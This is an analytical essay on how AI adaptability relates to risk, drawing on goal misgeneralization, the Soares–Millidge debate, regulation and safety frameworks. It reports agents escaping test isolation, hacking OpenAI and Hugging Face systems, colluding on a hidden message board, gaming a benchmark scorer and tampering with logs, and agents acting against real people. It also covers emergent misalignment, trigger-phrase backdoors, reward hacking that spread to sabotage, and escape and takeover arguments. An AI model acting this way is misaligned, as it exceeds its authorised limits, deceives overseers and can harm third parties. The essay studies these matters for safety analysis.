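In CoinRun, at least, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere. Further learning can also help. According to *CoinRun*, a different algorithm learned the right goal by continuing to learn on levels with moved coins, even though it received no rewards there.

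All these remedies need someone to notice the ambiguity, or at least to supply situations that expose it. That is easy with one coin but much harder with a system that does thousands of jobs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this difficulty. Two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it, so observing the training can't reveal which one the system has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to test whether knowing the procedure is enough to predict what an agent will pursue.

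The CoinRun agent could only play one game. The experiment proves that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, but it can't show how often this will happen in a system with much broader training.

### Do abilities generalise further than goals?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, a system's tendency to do what its developers want. He expects that, by default, a very capable system's abilities will carry over to new tasks while its alignment will not.

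Soares argues that training pushes different systems towards accurate reasoning. If one system learns to design bridges and another learns to treat diseases, false beliefs lead to failure in both jobs, and the accurate reasoning that each system develops also works in other fields. Soares calls this pull an attractor. He sees no comparable pull towards the goals developers prefer, because accurate reasoning is equally useful for almost any goal.

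His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this gave people hunger and sexual desire. Those drives served reproduction well enough until people became able to reason about their own lives and invented contraception. Human abilities had extended to rocketry and medicine, but people had not come to see leaving more descendants, the "goal" of the process that shaped them, as the purpose of eating or sex.

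Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to accept being switched off in a variety of games and to answer moral questions well. The training seems to work. Then the system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, a change he calls the "sharp left turn". A system that is switched off can achieve little, so the habit of accepting shutdown now conflicts with nearly every goal the system might have, and Soares expects the system to drop the habit.

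Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, instead thinks that a system's alignment with human values will probably carry over to new situations better than its capabilities. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, points out that it is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers who train language models with human feedback often use a second model to score the answers, and this second model can be a small addition to the main one. Human values also appear throughout the training data, because people constantly discuss them. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad, whereas too much caution in acting would keep it from achieving much.

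*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, illustrates Millidge's side with the example of a person who firmly opposes making a deadly plague but has no idea how to make one. Preferences can cover things nobody yet knows how to do. If an AI acquired such preferences, they could still guide it after its abilities had grown well beyond their present level.

The two arguments partly address different questions. Millidge gives good reasons to think that an AI will be able to recognise what people value, but Soares doesn't deny this. Soares had already said that good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, because his concern is what the system will act on. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* takes the same view, and adds that neural networks' bias towards simple solutions helps intelligent behaviour generalise more than it helps aligned behaviour.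 Millidge concedes that he does not fully understand how to instil values in some kinds of system. He also accepts that a system which optimises hard for a judge's approval may find the judge's mistakes.

Soares's case also has gaps. It relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, which had no foresight and could not inspect a mind or revise its training halfway through. The review, though mostly pessimistic, also rejects evolution as a close comparison. It attributes the danger to systems that generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without help. Such a system keeps creating options that its developers never considered. People can comment on each new option if they review the system's work at every stage, but if it works alone for months, they may learn of the options only after it has chosen. Much of the disagreement therefore stems from how much supervision each side assumes.

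An experiment could help decide between the two views by scoring ability and obedience separately in the same unfamiliar situations. Researchers could train a model to complete projects without exceeding an approved budget, then give it projects less and less like those in its training. The budget would have to make the projects harder to complete, and the researchers would have to record what the model did, not what it said was right. If the model completed 80% of the strangest projects but respected the budget in only 40% of them, the result would support Soares. If it completed 30% and respected the budget in 95%, Millidge would have the better case. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with stronger models and less supervision.

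Soares predicts a break only once abilities spread very far, so good results from today's models wouldn't refute him, which he admits is inconvenient. He says he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without the break, or if a better technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model. A long run of good results from increasingly capable models couldn't settle the matter, but it should still lower anyone's confidence in his prediction.

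### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that are absent from the new data. Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not disclose it. They then asked the model about subjects other than code.

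On eight open-ended questions that the researchers selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice for someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

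The controls help explain the effect. A model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user explained that they needed it for a computer security class. That model also stayed almost entirely normal, though only the apparent intention behind the code had changed. The model seems to have learned something like "I am an assistant who harms users" from the original requests and "I help with teaching" from the ones that mentioned a class.

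The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. This model showed the same broad misalignment on other subjects, but only when the phrase was present. A tester who did not know the phrase could ask thousands of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same effect as insecure code by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. One model became misaligned with only a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, so the whole change passed through one number in one layer. A change that small could hardly have taught the model a new set of values, so it probably strengthened something already present from pretraining.

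Researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity that may explain the misalignment. The pattern was strongest in text from morally dubious characters, and it became more active in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of speaker, so the easiest way to fit examples of harmful help may be to imitate the kind of speaker who would give it. The researchers restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

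A more recent study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect is uneven and partly predictable. The researchers used a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. Developers might therefore be able to find the most vulnerable subjects before they fine-tune. The researchers also varied the pace of learning, hoping the model would learn the narrow task without becoming more broadly misaligned. They found no strong case in which it learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. The internal changes on training questions overlapped considerably with those on unrelated questions, as one would expect if a single shared change caused both.

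Developers can also monitor such changes directly. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes work on "persona vectors", in which researchers compare a model's internal activity with and without a trait such as maliciousness, then use the difference to strengthen or weaken that trait. The method does not show what the model has learned about evil in general. Evans's research also gives a reason not to rely on cleaning the data. When one model generates training material for another, unwanted traits can pass from the first to the second even after developers have removed the visibly bad examples.

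Learning to cheat can also lead to wider misalignment. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage other work and pretend to behave well. The researchers had deliberately given it information about the cheats. When they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour mostly disappeared. This resembles Betley's control with the security class, where an innocent explanation also kept narrow training from causing wider bad behaviour.

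The best reason not to be alarmed by these results is that the effect is limited and often repairable. The rates mostly describe answers to questions, most of the answers remained ordinary, and a small amount of good data undid much of the damage. The trigger experiment makes this less reassuring, because developers can repair only the problems they have noticed. The results also bear on the dispute between Soares and Millidge. A trait that resembles a value can spread far beyond the data that produced it, which Soares's argument might lead one to doubt. But the trait that spreads may be the opposite of what the developers wanted.

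### Agents that left their assigned tasks

A system that is good at finding new ways to reach a goal may find some that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a highly capable, unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

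OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarises their findings. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

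This changes the early explanation of the motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to the investigators' later account, the agents already had a way to cheat and spent much of their effort getting it past the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a high score and showed no sign of wanting to cause damage.

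Fortune also wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking. But at least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to a passage that readers quoted in a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong.

CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the agents' behaviour in July had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

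The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. On July 28, it noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations on the live internet, in ten of the test's 122 runs (about 8%). AISI's summary describes a single challenge, while the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes refers to two.

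Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, of the seven models that took part, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions included sending malicious files to real people. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 engaged in sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm. It is unsure how far the model recognised that the people were real.

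The two incidents differ in what the agents had to overcome:

| | OpenAI's evaluation | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents got around controls to obtain it | AISI provided it |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Developers' cybersecurity filters switched off |
| Assigned task | Hacking benchmark | Cybersecurity challenges |
| Outcome | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | No known harm |

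Known skill explains much of both. The evaluators were measuring hacking ability, so the agents mostly used an expected ability on targets that were off limits. The damage at Hugging Face also required weak containment. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is the strongest reason not to treat the incident as a forecast of what customers' agents will do. But OpenAI is assessing its own safeguards, and evaluators will sometimes have to switch such safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

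Adaptability probably explains how the agents got from one step to the next. A program that could only solve the set challenges would have stayed within them, however weak the containment was. OpenAI's agents turned a message board into a way to cooperate, developed a general cheat in hours and changed their approach when the scorer rejected it. But the early start in May complicates this account, because if months of reinforcement learning had rewarded similar cheating, the agents may have been repeating a habit more than inventing a plan. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants investigators to answer, along with whether the behaviour appeared suddenly and whether OpenAI's remedies would address its causes.

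The existing investigation could not go that far. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from July 7 to July 13, which excludes the period when the behaviour first emerged.

AISI's figures help a little more in separating the causes, because all seven models were tested with internet access and without the usual filters. Five of them took no unsanctioned action, so access alone was not enough. The other two may have been better at hacking, better at improvising or less inclined to stay within the task. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or, without the number of runs for each model, to establish that Mythos 5 was more prone to unsanctioned actions than the others. Investigators could learn more by running the same models in a sealed copy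 of the internet, on one set of tasks that needed only familiar techniques and another that needed new ones. If unsanctioned actions were just as common on the familiar tasks, adaptability would be a poor explanation for them.

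## Whether risk rises from narrow to general to superintelligent systems

Many warnings about advanced AI assume that a system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more adaptable. The argument has three steps:

1. Narrow systems adapt least, general-purpose systems adapt more, and a superintelligence would adapt most.
2. Greater adaptability gives a system more ways to cause harm and leaves people fewer ways to stop it.
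3. Risk therefore rises from narrow to general-purpose to superintelligent systems.

The claim about which systems adapt most is only a rough tendency, because the definitions of the three categories do not directly include adaptability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which builds on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, rejects the idea that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow to general to superintelligent. It predicts systems that are superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others. Even in their best fields, these systems would sometimes make errors that few people would make. Such a system could become dangerous at one task long before people considered it general.

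A small calculation shows why adaptability might still matter. Suppose a system could reach some harmful result by n different routes, and its operators succeed in blocking each one with probability q. The chance that at least one route remains open is:

P(open) = 1 − q^n

If each block works 99% of the time, a system that can use only one route has a 1% chance of finding it open. The chance that at least one route is open rises to about 10% with 10 routes and about 63% with 100. An adaptable system can learn to use routes that a rigid one can't, so it has more chances of finding one open. But these figures assume that the blocks fail independently, and some don't, because a single measure such as disconnecting a computer from the internet can close hundreds of routes at once. An open route also does no harm if the system never looks for it.

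### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to skill. He counts the ability to learn new tasks as part of generality, so he does not treat adaptability separately.

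His argument is partly about predictability. A chess program may make a move nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. With a general-purpose system, people may also fail to predict which fields it can work in and what kinds of things it will do there. Autonomy makes this worse because the system acts on its conclusions without waiting for a person to decide.

Aguirre also expects a system with all three properties, at the level of the best human experts, to replace people outright. He thinks the race to build one will concentrate power and could lead to war, and that many of these dangers would remain even if the system reliably did what its owners wanted. This part of his argument depends more on what the system can do and who owns it than on how fast it learns.

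He proposes regulating systems by how many of the properties they have:

| Tier | System | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None for training, possibly an approved safety case before release |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration for training, then an approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety plan before training, then guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off switch |
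| 4 | Any model above a cap on computing power | Banned unless governments agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The cap would be 10^27 calculations in training or 10^20 per second in use.

Assigning tiers by counting properties gives some odd results. Aguirre lists MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts a program known for playing games in tier 2. A narrow tool with expert skill in virology would be strong only in intelligence, so it would fall in tier 1, which has fewer requirements. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that such a tool should probably go in a higher tier, even if it takes no actions itself. This exception is sensible, but it means a regulator has to consider what a system is skilled at.

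The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre classes a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it act on its own, so a chatbot could count as autonomous if a simple harness would turn it into an agent. This definition covers some of the abilities that people add after testing, but it also leaves few highly capable general systems that would qualify as passive. Aguirre accepts that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do.

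### Yudkowsky and Soares on superhuman AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares defend a starker version of the ranking. The central claim of their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree and judge it by how much a system can learn. In their book's online supplement, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* compares two people new to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and avoid traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares think some methods of learning resemble Beth's, and they consider the algorithms behind AlphaGo, variants of which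 also mastered chess and Atari games, more general than Deep Blue. They admit that they cannot define generality formally and that nobody has a mature theory of it.

Adaptability is only part of their case for danger. Another page of the supplement, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, sets out their basic claims. The first is that AI will probably acquire whatever allows humans to build rockets and cities, and will then surpass humans. The second is that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own stubbornly, because stubborn pursuit helps with many tasks. Their case depends on the second claim, because a system able to harm people in many ways might otherwise have no tendency to do so.

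Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the last step of the ranking less important than their book's reputation suggests. They call superintelligence "plausibly overkill", because an AI only somewhat smarter than the best humans might be enough to cause extinction. If so, moving from superhuman AI to superintelligence could make extinction more likely but could not make the outcome worse.

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* suggests that some useful research systems might be "weak and narrow enough to be passively safe", just as GPT-3 was not smart enough to kill anyone. But it calls a project to build biomedical AIs at or above human level extremely dangerous, and MIRI expects that most versions of such a project would kill everyone if they succeeded. MIRI therefore does not think that restricting a powerful system to medical work would be enough to make it safe.

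*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which makes it the highest-risk category by definition. This suits a treaty, which has to specify what it is meant to prevent, but it isn't evidence that very adaptable systems are the most dangerous. Nobody could safely test whether a system met the definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

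A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. They maintain that their case does not need a detailed theory of intelligence, just as a person can see a truck coming without knowing how its engine works. The comparison supports their claim that AI will keep improving, because people can observe the improvement from outside. It is less convincing for their claim about goals, because a future system's goals will depend on its training and internal workings. The CoinRun experiments showed that two different goals can produce the same behavior until conditions change.

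### Wide ability without one wide-ranging agent

Each of Drexler's AI services would have a limited task, budget and time to finish. If he is right, a society could have a superintelligent level of service without a superintelligent agent. Ranking risk from narrow to general to superintelligent systems would then be mistaken, because it would treat the range of tasks the services cover together as the range of a single system.

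Aguirre recommends something similar and cites Drexler's model. He would combine components that are each well short of AGI and have them communicate in ways that people can follow. The combined system would still be highly general and capable, so its safety would depend on whether people could control how the parts worked together.

Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend combining specialist systems for high-stakes work, with engineers designing the coordination between them, because they expect better performance. In their introduction, they describe people who expect disaster, people who expect something like utopia and people who expect a normal technology, and they attribute much of the disagreement to vague terms. They draw no conclusion about risk from Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, even though they want researchers to make adaptation as fast as possible and fast adaptation is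 the source of the danger in the ranking argument.

The usual reply to Drexler is that agents will outcompete services. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system that chooses its own actions can also choose what data to collect and what to compute next, so it will learn faster and do more than a tool that waits for instructions. Companies would have a strong incentive to turn their tools into agents. Drexler can answer that a service may act independently within a bounded task. For example, a company could let an agent repair one program for an hour without giving it open-ended control of the business.

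The agents' message board in OpenAI's July incident shows why enforcing those bounds matters, because dividing work among separate systems gives little protection if the systems can find a way to communicate. The agents were general-purpose models, so the incident doesn't show how Drexler's specialists would behave.

### Control and the pace of deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the ranking for a different reason. In their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", they argue that danger depends more on a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world, than on its intelligence. People decide how much power to give a system. They can restrict its permissions, monitor and audit what it does, and build in automatic cut-offs, without inspecting every decision.

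They also argue that much of the defence against misuse should sit outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers, because a model alone often lacks the information to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. A marketer and a fraudster could both request a persuasive email, and the text might be the same. A more adaptable model might write better fraudulent emails, but these defences would not depend on the model refusing to write them.

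Their other main argument is that slow adoption would give people time to find faults and set limits before a system gained much power. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as language models, from the products built on it, such as an AI code editor, and from early adoption and later adaptation by society. He sees a large gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product will be useful. The essay cites Epic's sepsis model as a reason for organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

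oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that the conclusion does not follow. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. She nonetheless thinks that some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor favour may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology should not slow the development of its own defences. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that relied more on their brains. If machines take over much of that work too, including most of a chief executive's decisions, it is unclear what people would move to.

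Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the dispute in November 2025, when they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, who had predicted very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

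The July incident supports the "normal technology" view's emphasis on control but weakens its argument that slow adoption limits risk. Better containment could have stopped the agents. But most of the activity came from an unreleased model in OpenAI's own research environment, and slow adoption by hospitals and businesses can't protect anyone from harm that a system causes before its release.

### Five cases

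The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections. "Access" means the accounts, equipment and information a system can use.

| Case | Adaptability | Skill | Autonomy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bot | Very low | High at bidding | High | One account with a spending limit |
| Protein-design tool | Low | Very high at protein design | Very low | None of its own |
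| Chatbot without tools | High within a conversation | High in many subjects | Low | Text sent to its user |
| Autonomous general agent | High within a task | High in many subjects | High | Internet, files, passwords and software |
| Hypothetical superintelligence | Presumably very high | Far above human in nearly every field | Not specified | Not specified |

If the chatbot and the agent run on the same model, they would rank about equally in adaptability. But the chatbot needs a person to carry out any harmful plan it writes, while the agent may be able to act on the plan itself. The models in AISI's evaluation, for example, could not have taken their unsanctioned actions by answering questions in a chat window.

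The ranking also puts the chatbot above the protein-design tool, although neither is more dangerous for every user. An expert with a laboratory who wanted to design a toxin might find the specialised tool much more useful, while a novice who could not operate that tool might get more from the chatbot.

The auction bot is the least adaptable system, and also the least risky as long as it can lose only a few hundred dollars. It may no longer rank last in risk if its owner removes the spending limit. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, caused its system to send more than four million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The system acted quickly, without supervision, and with access to a great deal of money, so it could cause this loss without learning or planning.

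Adaptability matters more when two systems have the same access. Suppose an office leaves the password to its main computer system in a folder that both an auction bot and a general agent can read. The bot can't do anything with the password, but the agent could recognise what it was for and log in. If the office then changed the password, a program written to use the old one would stop working, while the agent might look for another way in. OpenAI's agents similarly changed their approach after the scoring software rejected their cheats. An adaptable system can make more use of any access it has, and a single countermeasure is less likely to stop it.

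The risk from superintelligence is the hardest to rank, because the definition doesn't specify how autonomously the system acts or what it can access. A superintelligence that could only answer mathematical questions from inside a sealed computer might pose less immediate danger than today's agents do with a hospital's passwords. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that it would not stay sealed, because a system that capable could persuade people to release it or find a flaw in its containment. Their argument should be taken seriously, since current agents have already got around weaker controls, but it depends on the system being very skilled and having a goal that escape would serve, as well as being adaptable.

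Ranking risk as rising from narrow to general to superintelligent systems is reasonable when the systems have similar goals, autonomy and access. The ranking becomes unreliable when those differ, as they do for most systems in use.

### Adaptability in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses the idea of adaptability in two ways. Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, says that one "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that adaptiveness here means self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while it is in use, so that it might later give a different result for the same input.

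A system needs some autonomy to fall under the definition, but the word "may" makes adaptation after release optional. The Act therefore covers a sepsis model that stays fixed as well as one that retrains itself every night. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

It is unclear whether in-context learning counts as adaptiveness. A language model may answer a question differently after reading three examples, but the examples are part of its input. In-context learning would therefore not count if adaptiveness means giving different results for the same input. It might count under the guidelines' broader description of adaptiveness as the ability to discover patterns beyond those in the training data. The answer matters little for the definition itself, since adaptiveness is optional.

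The Act's rules for general-purpose models use adaptability in a sense closer to the one in the ranking argument. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing them for serious dangers and reporting incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that trigger these duties if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, one-hundredth of Aguirre's proposed cap. The Commission can also designate a model below that level using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) covers test results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it can learn new and distinct tasks, how autonomous it is, and which tools it can use.

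Point (e) lists adaptability alongside generality, autonomy and access, which avoids the main error in the simple ranking. But it sets no unit for measuring adaptability and no threshold at which a model becomes risky. A regulator who used ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have to decide which of GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores to count.

Training compute is much easier to measure. Aguirre would also rely on it, but describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Measuring compute can miss a small model that learns efficiently or one that gains ability from a better harness. The presumption is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine first, and the criteria in Annex XIII let the Commission reach models that the presumption misses.

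### Medical devices that change in use

American rules for medical devices require developers to define a device's adaptability in advance. Normally, a company that makes a significant change to an approved device has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for another review. Since the law changed in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

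Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, a company's plan should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Such a plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on each hospital's records, provided that every new version caught at least as many cases as the old one on a separate set of patients. It could not extend the model to diagnosing cancer, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

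Under a comparable rule in the EU AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes that the developer specified in the original one. The Act also requires their developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data used for later learning. False sepsis alerts could create the same kind of problem.

This approach works well when the task is stable and someone can measure whether an update improved the system. A general-purpose model is much harder to regulate this way, since users can give it tasks its developer never listed and it can learn them without an update.

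### Developers' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that crossed a threshold in one of them needed stronger safeguards, regardless of how well it learned other tasks. Google DeepMind's framework likewise defines "critical capability levels" for separate types of danger.

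Adaptability appears in OpenAI's framework under the heading "autonomous replication and adaptation", which concerns whether a model could copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down. But OpenAI listed this as a subject that needed more research, and didn't give it the full thresholds it set for the three tracked areas. One of its conditions for tracking an ability was that the company could measure it.

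Named abilities have the practical advantage of being easier to test than general adaptability. A company can test, for example, whether a model helps novices make a known biological weapon. Adaptability still affects how the company should run such a test, because the gpt-oss experiment showed that a modified copy of a model may cross a threshold that the released version does not.

A list of abilities is less useful against dangers it omits. OpenAI could classify the hacking in July under cybersecurity in its framework, but none of the framework's three tracked areas described unauthorised cooperation among agents.
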